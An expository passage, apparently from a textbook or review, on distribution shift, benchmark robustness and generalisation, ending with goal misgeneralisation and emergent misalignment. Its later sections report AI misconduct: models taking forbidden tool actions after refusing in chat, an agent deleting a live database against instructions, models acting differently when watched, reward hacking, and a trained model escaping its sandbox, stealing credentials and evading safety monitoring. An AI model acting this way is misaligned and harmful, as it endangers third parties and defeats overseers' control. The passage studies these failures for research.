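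Robust methods have similar limits in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. Like DRO, these methods often plan for the worst case, choosing the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable change in the environment. Others train the system in simulators whose physical properties vary randomly. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 algorithms under 273 combinations of disturbances, such as noisy observations, delayed actions and altered physics. The robust methods did better on average than standard ones, but both became much worse as the disturbances grew stronger. Methods did not reliably do best on the kind of shift they were designed to handle.

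### Accuracy on the line

The success of ordinary training in DomainBed fits a pattern that Recht and colleagues saw earlier in ImageNetV2, where models with higher accuracy on the old photographs also had higher accuracy on the new ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to other tasks, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. On many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line when their accuracy after the shift was plotted against their accuracy before it, even though they differed in design, amount of training data and training time.

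The line is usually straighter if one first stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 51% removes one error in 50, while raising it from 98% to 99% removes half the errors, so equal gains in percentage points aren't equally hard.

If accuracy under shift mostly follows ordinary accuracy, a high score on a shifted test may only mean that a model is good in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is the distance from the line:

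effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from the model's ordinary accuracy

Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the old ones (1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points). A model with 80% accuracy on the old photographs should therefore reach 68.6% on the new ones. If it reaches 72%, its effective robustness is the 3.4-point difference. The best model in the original study was only 0.4 points above the line, so almost all of its advantage over older models under shift came from its higher accuracy on the old photographs.

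A method can raise effective robustness without being useful. For example, it might lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 70% on the old test and from 68.6% to 60% on the new one. The new-test accuracy predicted from the old-test accuracy falls to 57.5%, so the model has an effective robustness of 2.5 points even though it is worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a method improves accuracy under shift compared with the same model without it.

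"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) found that most methods gave no effective robustness to natural shifts, including many that helped with artificial corruption. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but even that left most of the gap in accuracy between the original and shifted test data.

The linear relation doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues found it much weaker on Camelyon17 and on some artificial corruptions of small images. It reversed on the coloured digits, where ordinary training did better than IRM in the training domains and far worse in the test domain. Such a reversal is likely when a feature raises accuracy in familiar conditions but misleads the model in new ones. The relation is also only an average tendency. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks, for example, were almost equally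 accurate on ordinary photographs but differed more on pixelated ones. A developer can expect a model that is more accurate in familiar conditions to do better under many shifts, but still has to test for any particular one.

### CLIP and the variety of its training data

CLIP was the first widely known model to score far above the line on several of the ImageNet tests. OpenAI trained it to match images with their captions. To classify a photograph, a user gives it a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one that matches best. It can therefore classify ImageNet's photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

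Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 network trained on ImageNet. Both had an accuracy of 76.2% on the usual test.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts that a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet will have 64.4% accuracy on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 scores almost exactly that, and CLIP scores 5.7 points higher. CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A exaggerates its advantage, because that benchmark was built from photographs that a model similar to ResNet-101 had misclassified.

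CLIP learned from captions, used a different loss function from earlier models, and had a much larger and more varied training set. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to determine which of these differences made CLIP more robust. In one experiment, they paired some of ImageNet's photographs with their original Flickr text and trained models on the pairs. Learning from captions gave these models little or none of CLIP's effective robustness. They concluded that the variety of the training data was the main cause, and that the size of the dataset, the captions and the loss function contributed little.

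Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment using only natural photographs supports the same conclusion. More data doesn't always help. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on images from six sources and found that no source was best for every shift. Combining sources could make a model less robust than training on the best one alone.

ImageNet isn't CLIP's training distribution, so accuracy on ImageNet is a poor measure of how well CLIP performs on familiar inputs. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated the predicted accuracy from several test sets that together represented the models' different training data, and models like CLIP then showed less effective robustness. CLIP's higher accuracy on drawings is equally useful whatever explains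 it, but the explanation affects how accurate one should expect CLIP to be on inputs that are rare on the web, such as images from a new kind of medical scanner.

In Li and colleagues' 2025 LAION-C results, recent large models did better than ResNet-50. The comparison can't show how much size contributed, because the models also differ in design and training data. Without training on the test's distortions, even the best large model was about 20 points less accurate than a model trained on them, so on this test scale had not replaced relevant data.

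### How fine-tuning can reduce robustness

Developers often fine-tune a broadly trained model such as CLIP, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. This usually raises accuracy on data like the new training set. Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's features fixed and trained only a new final classifier on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted tests, which contain the same kinds of objects, fell slightly.

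Training a whole pretrained network on new data can make it less robust than training only its final classifier. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on ten datasets with shifts in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Training the whole network gave 2% higher accuracy on familiar data but 7% lower accuracy under shift. They argue that the new final classifier starts with random values, so its early errors are large, and that correcting these errors also changes the network's features in ways that suit the new training examples but may not suit others. Training the final classifier first and the rest of the network afterwards avoids much of this. It gave 10% higher accuracy under shift than training everything from the start, and slightly higher accuracy on familiar data.

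Another remedy is to average the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_original + α × θ_fine-tuned

With α = 0 the result is the original model, and with α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, found that values in between could keep most of the benefit of fine-tuning on ImageNet while recovering much of the lost robustness. Accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet was 4 to 6 points higher than with earlier ways of fine-tuning CLIP, and accuracy on ImageNet itself also rose. The method adds no computation when the model is in use. It can only preserve robustness the original model already had, so it would not help with a shift the original model also handled badly.

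## What does distribution shift look like for language models and agents?

A large language model has several training distributions because it is trained in stages, whereas a network trained on ImageNet has only one, which its developers can inspect. In pretraining, the language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a collection drawn from much of the public web. In instruction fine-tuning, it learns from a far smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can be out-of-distribution for one stage but not for another. For example, if developers fine-tune a model only on English prompts, a French request is out-of-distribution for fine-tuning, although pretraining probably included a great deal of French.

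The definition of distribution shift, P_train ≠ P_deploy, still applies, but we have to specify which training distribution P_train refers to. Outsiders often can't determine the pretraining distribution because companies rarely publish the data. The same problem arose with CLIP and drawings, and it is worse for a model trained on most kinds of text that people write.

Researchers without access to a model's training data can still change a well-known question so that the exact new version is unlikely to have appeared anywhere. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) does this with GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems, by replacing the numbers, keeping the solution steps and recalculating the answers. On problems they had first answered correctly, three openly available models lost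 12 to 26 percentage points of accuracy. On two collections of shorter, more regular problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

Memorised answers would produce a fall like the one on GSM8K, but so would unreliable arithmetic. Suppose a model solves these problems 85% of the time. If researchers keep only the problems it got right and test it on equally hard new versions, its score will fall from 100% to about 85% without any distribution shift.

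### Changes in what users ask

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) introduces LENS, a framework that avoids the problem of pretraining data by starting from the same pretrained model each time and varying only the prompts used for fine-tuning. The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The study uses the first prompt and response from each of 479,000 English conversations.

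They divided the prompts in three ways. For time, they sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months. For user groups, they treated each internet address as one user and grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. For location, they used nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo. This gave 27 training sets. They fine-tuned three small models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each set, which produced 81 models.

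To measure how far the prompts had shifted, the researchers mainly relied on a score called MAUVE. It uses the language model's internal representation of each prompt to sort prompts into clusters. If P gives the frequency of each cluster in the training prompts and Q its frequency in the new ones, MAUVE compares both with mixtures of the two:

R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1

The score measures how similar two collections are, from close to 0 for very different ones to close to 1 for similar ones. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

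To measure performance, Seegmiller and Preum compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the test setting. Both models answered 100 new prompts from that setting, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or called a tie.

| What differed | Settings tested | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
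| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The three loss rates average 73%. A loss rate is the share of comparisons that the model lost, and a judge may prefer one answer to another by a small margin, so this average doesn't establish the large drop in performance that Seegmiller and Preum describe. The comparison shows how much a developer would gain from having the right fine-tuning data, not how much worse the model's answers are on new prompts than on familiar ones.

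The gain from matching training data is real, at least by GPT-4o's judgement. The researchers tested every pair of user groups and every pair of locations in both directions, and the model with matching data nearly always won. If Tokyo's prompts were simply better training data than California's, the model trained on them would have won on California's prompts too. The larger Qwen model did no better against its oracle than the smaller one.

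MAUVE did not predict the size of the loss well, however. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different months, yet the loss rate across user groups was twice as high. The test's design may partly explain this. The oracle for month 7 trained on everything up to month 7, so it shared much of its data with the model trained up to month 3, which lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%. The oracle for a user group had no such overlap with the model it was compared against.

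An oracle for heavy users may also have benefited from training on near-copies of its test prompts, even though Seegmiller and Preum kept the two sets separate. When they read 90 pairs of prompts chosen to show the shifts clearly, they found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. They also found that prompts became longer over time and contained more instructions about format.

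The researchers also measured perplexity, which is how improbable a model finds a text, and the result illustrates the difference between fine-tuning and pretraining. Prompts from a different user group had no higher perplexity than randomly chosen ones. They suspect that pretraining had already made such text familiar, but the losses occurred anyway. The results apply most directly to small models that a company adapts for a particular group of customers, since the developers of general assistants can fine-tune on a much wider range of prompts.

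### Refusals that do not carry over

In safety training, too, a model learns from examples. Developers train it to refuse certain harmful requests and want it to refuse others as well. But pretraining covers many more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model may understand a request well enough to carry it out without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues called this "mismatched generalisation" in 2023. More capable models don't necessarily have less of this problem, because the more kinds of request a model can carry out, the more its refusals have to cover.

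Tool use is a current test case for distribution shift. A tool is a function that a model can call, for example to place a trade or open a patient's record. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in conversation also refuse to act on it. They wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, one as an ordinary chat message and another that gave the model tools. A program then checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as submitting an order without the required approval.

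Their main measure counts only requests that the model had refused in chat:

divergence = (requests refused in chat but followed by a forbidden action with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

Each model received 384 harmful requests. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of them in chat, but when it had tools it took a forbidden action on about 150 of those, a divergence of 52%. The last two columns show the divergence with neutral standing instructions and with standing instructions that included explicit safety reminders.

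| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence overall | Neutral instructions | Safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R had the lowest figure, but this isn't evidence of good judgement. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was forbidden, and it also rarely used tools for harmless requests. The chat version didn't mention tools while the other version named them, so the divergence reflects the change in wording as well as the availability of tools.

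Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activity on harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave them a signal associated with refusal. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker signal predicted forbidden calls in all five, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. But restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only a minority of the forbidden calls in most models, so the weakened signal is only part of the explanation. The intervention worked mainly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

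These were open models, and several were small or old. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model sometimes declined a request in words but attempted the forbidden action in the same interaction. Explicit safety instructions made this less common, but 219 cases remained across the six models. The standard was strict, because in most of the test domains any call to a tool that opens sensitive data counted as forbidden. A model that opened a record and then declined to reveal it would have failed. Most of the requests also used wording designed to get past refusals, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary users would see this.

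Neither study can establish that distribution shift is the whole cause, because outsiders don't know how many examples of tool use the models' safety training contained. As with Zech and colleagues' X-rays, developers can't substitute a test in one setting for a test in another. The next section discusses whether a model's learned goals carry over to new situations.

### Harm detectors have training distributions too

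In addition to refusals, developers use separate classifiers to detect harmful requests, and these can also fail under shift. One kind, a probe, is a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activity while it processes a request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One standard design missed about 10% of harmful requests in short inputs and 88% in long ones.

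The same design missed only about 1% of long inputs when its training included them, so they were not inherently too hard to classify. Kramár and colleagues also found designs that worked on most long inputs after training only on short ones. These findings informed the probes that Google deployed.

Such a failure would be easy to overlook in ordinary monitoring. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, missing 88% of them instead of 10% would lower the detector's overall accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points, and it would cause no extra false alarms for users to complain about. A developer who adds a detector because refusals may not generalise therefore has to test the detector under shift too, since both could fail on the same unfamiliar inputs.

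### What else can change around an agent

An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, and each result becomes part of its next input. This adds ways for deployment to differ from training, even if users keep making the same requests.

The tools an agent uses may change soon after it passes its tests. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that companies move databases, change the format of the data their software returns and update their collections of tools.

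Permissions are a source of concept shift because they can change the right action while everything on the screen stays the same. Deleting a table may be correct in a test copy of a database and disastrous in the live one. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The incident shows the damage an agent with such permissions can do, though it isn't clear that unfamiliar conditions caused the deletion.

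Errors compound over long tasks, as they did for the racing program. After fifty steps, much of an agent's input is its own earlier decisions and their results. If it misreads a file at step 3, it may face a situation at step 30 that no competent demonstration would contain.

Other agents are another source of distribution shift. Suppose a company tests a purchasing agent against human sellers, and the sellers then start using agents too. The purchasing agent's inputs now depend on systems that other companies can update at any time. Those systems may also adapt to its behaviour, as loan applicants might adapt to a lender's model.

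### Do agent rankings transfer?

A company choosing an agent usually starts from a benchmark ranking. Image classifiers were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, but their order stayed much the same, so the old ranking was still useful. There is less evidence on whether agent rankings hold up, and it is less reassuring.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition with 149 teams whose agents worked on maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers scored the entries on a public leaderboard and again in a hidden evaluation. In the planning track, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.69 for 20 teams. Hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 for 13 teams.

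With so few teams, the execution result could reflect anything from a strong negative correlation (−0.64) to a moderate positive one (0.45), and Patel and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. The planning result is firmer, but the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many tied in the public ranking. Teams may also have tuned their agents to the public leaderboard, which would weaken the correlation even if the hidden tasks were the same kind as the public ones.

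They also cite an analysis of agents on six benchmarks, where rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. This analysis doesn't rely on a single small competition, but its benchmarks test different skills, and nobody would expect the best web-browsing agent to also be the best programmer. Patel and colleagues list the ImageNetV2 study as earlier evidence that rankings change under modest shifts. This is misleading, because the main change in that study was in the scores.

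The paper proposes judging a leaderboard by its predictive validity, the correlation between its ranking and the ranking on tasks outside it. It suggests three tests of increasing difficulty. Researchers could hold back a random part of the benchmark, rank agents on some types of equipment and test them on another, or reword the tasks and add irrelevant details. The paper runs no new experiments, so it is still unknown how well current leaderboards would do on these tests.

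### Reliability when conditions vary

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

They first ran each task five times without changing anything. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency is the average over all tasks of

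(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task, or on none, gets a consistency score of 1 for that task. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models. Low consistency matters for any study of shift because an agent that fails one run in five under identical conditions may fail after a software update for reasons unrelated to the update.

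Next, the researchers changed the conditions in three ways. They made tools return errors or fail to respond, altered the names and formats that the tools used, and reworded the instructions without meaning to change the task. For each kind of change, the score is

robustness = accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1

Most models scored close to 1 for faulty tools and altered formats, but rewording the instructions still caused many of them to fail, and the newest models were only modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a more serious obstacle than a reworded request. One possible reason is that an agent can see from an error message that something is wrong, but gets no such signal when it misunderstands a request.

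A ratio doesn't show how good an agent is, since an agent that falls from 80% to 72% and one that falls from 30% to 27% both score 0.9. The near-perfect scores for altered formats also come from moderate changes, which the researchers warn are only part of what agents meet in practice.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, much less than accuracy did. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall score averages robustness, consistency and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, so it measures more than robustness to shift. Where older models already scored close to 1 for robustness, newer ones had little room to improve. Progress was slow mainly in consistency and in telling likely successes from likely failures.

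### Robots: changes before and during a task

The scene around a robot can change before it starts a task or while it is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests both kinds of change. It extends LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many systems now succeed at the original tasks more than 90% of the time.

Systems can score highly on LIBERO while relying on shortcuts. When researchers removed the object the robot was supposed to pick up, some systems still made the grasping movement. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless text, the movements hardly changed. When they moved the object, the robot reached for where it usually was, a position shortcut like the one in the stars and moons experiment. The researchers caution that these examples don't prove the systems memorised their movements.

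The benchmark has 22 fixed shifts, which the testers set before the task begins, and 20 changes that occur during it. Fixed shifts include new object positions, different camera angles and altered robot settings. During a task, the target may move, an obstacle may appear, or the camera may briefly stop working. The researchers tested 17 systems on eight tasks. The table gives success rates for five of the systems.

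| System | Original tasks | Fixed shifts | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

Across all 17 systems, success rates fell by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points under fixed shifts and by 16.7 to 32.5 points (26.5 on average) under changes during the task. The systems' ranking also changed, with FastWAM doing better than π0.5 on the original tasks but worse under both kinds of shift.

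The two sets contain different disturbances, so changes during a task are not necessarily easier to handle than changes made beforehand. Comparisons of similar disturbances gave mixed results. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the object's destination was changed before the task began, but only 29.2% when it was changed during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when the change came before the task and 60.8% when it came partway through. A developer who tests only scenes that stay fixed during the task would overestimate how well the system handles mid-task changes to the destination and underestimate how well it handles mid-task changes to the camera.

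Combinations of shifts caused the worst failures. Cosmos Policy succeeded 87.5% of the time under one fixed shift and 99.2% under another. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it would succeed about 87% of the time under both together, but it succeeded only 12.9% of the time. Four other systems scored between 9% and 13% on the same combination. The scores may be this similar because the combination made most of the eight tasks nearly impossible for any system. A system that always succeeds at one task and fails at the other seven would score 12.5%. People had checked that the tasks remained feasible under single shifts, but a pair of shifts can create an obstacle that neither creates alone.

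The researchers also tried different responses to a change during the task. Pausing raised the success rate of four systems by 19 to 28 points and lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16. Replaying movements from an undisturbed run made all five systems worse on average, presumably because the old movements no longer suited the scene. The researchers knew when the disturbance occurred in these tests, but a robot in use would have to detect it before responding.

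Training on examples of the shifts improved performance under some of them. The researchers trained π0.5 on ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks, with five kinds of disturbance, and tested it on other tasks. Average success under those disturbances rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came in tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. When the camera was changed, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

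## Does trained good conduct carry over to new situations?

After a distribution shift, a system may lose the ability to do its task, or it may keep its skills and use them for something its developers never intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent. The agent moves around a simulated landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses some for each wrong one. In training, a second character (the "expert") often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

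When the agent's view was upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When the expert was replaced by an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it as skillfully as before and kept losing reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so keeping its competence made the outcome worse. The agent also received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to change course.

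Following the anti-expert is an example of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that task. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system could do the intended task after a little extra training or prompting. Otherwise, they count it as lost competence.

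### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, so it could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. Plaut reports that an agent trained this way collected the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training.

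The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. It still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

A score alone could make this look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition of the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. A crude program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's 3.6-point advantage may come only from its greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

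Training could not have told the two goals apart. On every training level,

reward for getting the coin = reward for reaching the right-hand end

An agent that sought coins would therefore have received the same rewards as one that ran right, so training on more levels of the same kind would not have helped. The reward was correct, since the agent scored only by getting the coin. This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified reward, where the agent scores highly by doing something its developers don't want.

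As with the stars and moons, the data alone did not determine which rule the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents often learn a substitute goal because it is simpler to learn or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned reward only for opening the chests. During training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

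Varying the right feature in training can help a great deal. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. The 100,000 original levels had not achieved this because they varied in everything except the coin's position. Results were less encouraging in a maze experiment, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in a region at the top right during training. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large, even though the corner was already an imperfect guide when the region was smaller. The developers knew which feature to vary in both experiments, but developers of a more general system would have to guess. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed throughout any training run.

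### Which goal did the agent learn?

The agent's behaviour in CoinRun fits at least two goals, running to the right and going to the wall that the coin used to be next to. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, so "run to the right" was the better description.

The agent also had a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and so guides the learning of the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible, yet the component that chooses actions kept moving the agent past the wall. Neither component had learned to value the coin. It is hard to identify a single goal for such a system, except by describing what it does.

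Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether a failing system is pursuing a goal at all. Let τ be the path that the system takes through its environment. They compare how well two kinds of explanation account for it:

p_agent(τ) = the sum over possible goals R of [prior probability of R × probability of τ if the system pursues R]

p_device(τ) = the sum over fixed rules d of [prior probability of d × probability of τ if the system follows d]

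One test compares how probable a system's behaviour is if it is pursuing a goal (p_agent) with how probable it is if the system follows a fixed rule that links what it sees directly to an action (p_device). If reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a simulated agent that went to where its target used to be, and about 7% for one that moved at random once off its familiar path. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so nobody can use it to determine whether a language model is pursuing a goal.

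Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous than lost competence, since a capable system can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. The anti-expert supports the claim about capable systems. The claim about incompetent systems is too reassuring, because patients may die if a hospital relies on a sepsis alarm that misses most cases, even though the alarm isn't pursuing a wrong goal.

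### Alignment as generalisation

Plaut argues for defining alignment by an AI system's conduct, rather than by whether its true goal matches the one its designers intended, as people often do. Nobody can observe a true internal goal, and the idea may not even be coherent. Developers can observe that a system behaves well in certain situations, and they need to know whether it will do so in others. Plaut's example is a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, regardless of the legal and ethical limits its designers intended. If it never gets an opportunity to break the law, it behaves exactly like an aligned system.

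A model might also behave well only because people are watching. Plaut treats the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a critical distribution shift. This shift is hard to test because observing the system means supervising it. Developers can create situations that seem unobserved, but some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so good test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use.

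The rival view is that a system's goal matters in itself, because it determines what the system will do in untested situations. Shah and colleagues imagine two highly capable systems, one that does its task as intended and another that has a different goal but knows its operators may shut it down if it misbehaves. Both behave identically in training, so scores based on behaviour can't distinguish them. Adding more supervised situations wouldn't help, because the second system would behave well in those too.

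The two views predict different patterns of failure. If good conduct is a set of learned responses, failures should be scattered, occur mostly in situations that differ from training, and have no consistent direction. More varied training should fix them. If a system has a stable wrong goal, its failures should all serve that goal, even in situations that otherwise have little in common, and they should get worse as the system becomes more capable.

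A system that lacks experience would also respond to correction differently from one that has learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that has always booked restaurants for a user named Alice. During a pandemic, she asks for a video call instead. If the assistant only lacked experience with such requests, it would arrange the call. An assistant whose goal is to book restaurants might know what she prefers and still try to talk her out of it, even by lying about the risk of infection.

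The CoinRun results give each view some support. Attributing a goal to the agent led to the correct prediction that it would run through the permeable wall, which it had never encountered. But a small change in the training levels altered that goal considerably, and the agent had no way to hide anything from its trainers.

Plaut accepts that trying to be safe and failing is different from not trying. He also agrees that a wrong goal matters because it predicts future misconduct. The practical disagreement is therefore about which evidence to collect. A developer who focuses on conduct will test more kinds of situations, while one who worries about concealed goals will also want to examine the model's internal computation. Shah and colleagues warn, however, that a deceptive model might learn to evade this examination too.

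### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

The CoinRun agent learned something narrower than its developers intended, but language models can also generalise too broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, the models then produced insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and troubling responses to general requests unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

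In the comparison groups, neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material had this effect. Training on code, even flawed code, was therefore not enough to cause it, and what the models learned must have depended on the apparent reason for writing the code. One plausible interpretation is that supplying flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it fits a careless or malicious character, and that the training made the model more likely to behave like that character everywhere.

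Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples themselves. Something similar can arise by accident through reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by cheating, for example by changing the tests that check a program. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that had learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. The researchers had first taught the model about the available cheats, using invented documents. Preventing the cheating stopped the wider misconduct, and so did more varied safety training. A third remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which resembles the educational label on insecure code.

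Attempts to reproduce this with openly available models have had mixed results. The models usually learned to cheat, but wider misconduct appeared only in some runs and mainly on a few of the tests. In other experiments, where models discovered the cheats for themselves, wider misconduct hardly appeared, although the same models did become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples. The type of model, the variety of cheats and the training method could each explain the difference. Researchers are also less likely to publish attempts that find nothing, so the effect may be less reliable than it appears from published results.

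### A model that misbehaves when there is a score

Anthropic's later work suggests that such misconduct can be severe and still depend on the situation. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models, on 80 production environments that they knew allowed cheating.

In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a third party's systems even after describing them as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. But when there was no clear grader, or misconduct could not earn a high score, it appeared aligned.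 The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, of sabotaging research or of seeking reward beyond the current task.

Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. But this evidence doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of so much extra reinforcement learning. That would require a comparison with a model trained on similar tasks without the loopholes. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind recent real incidents.

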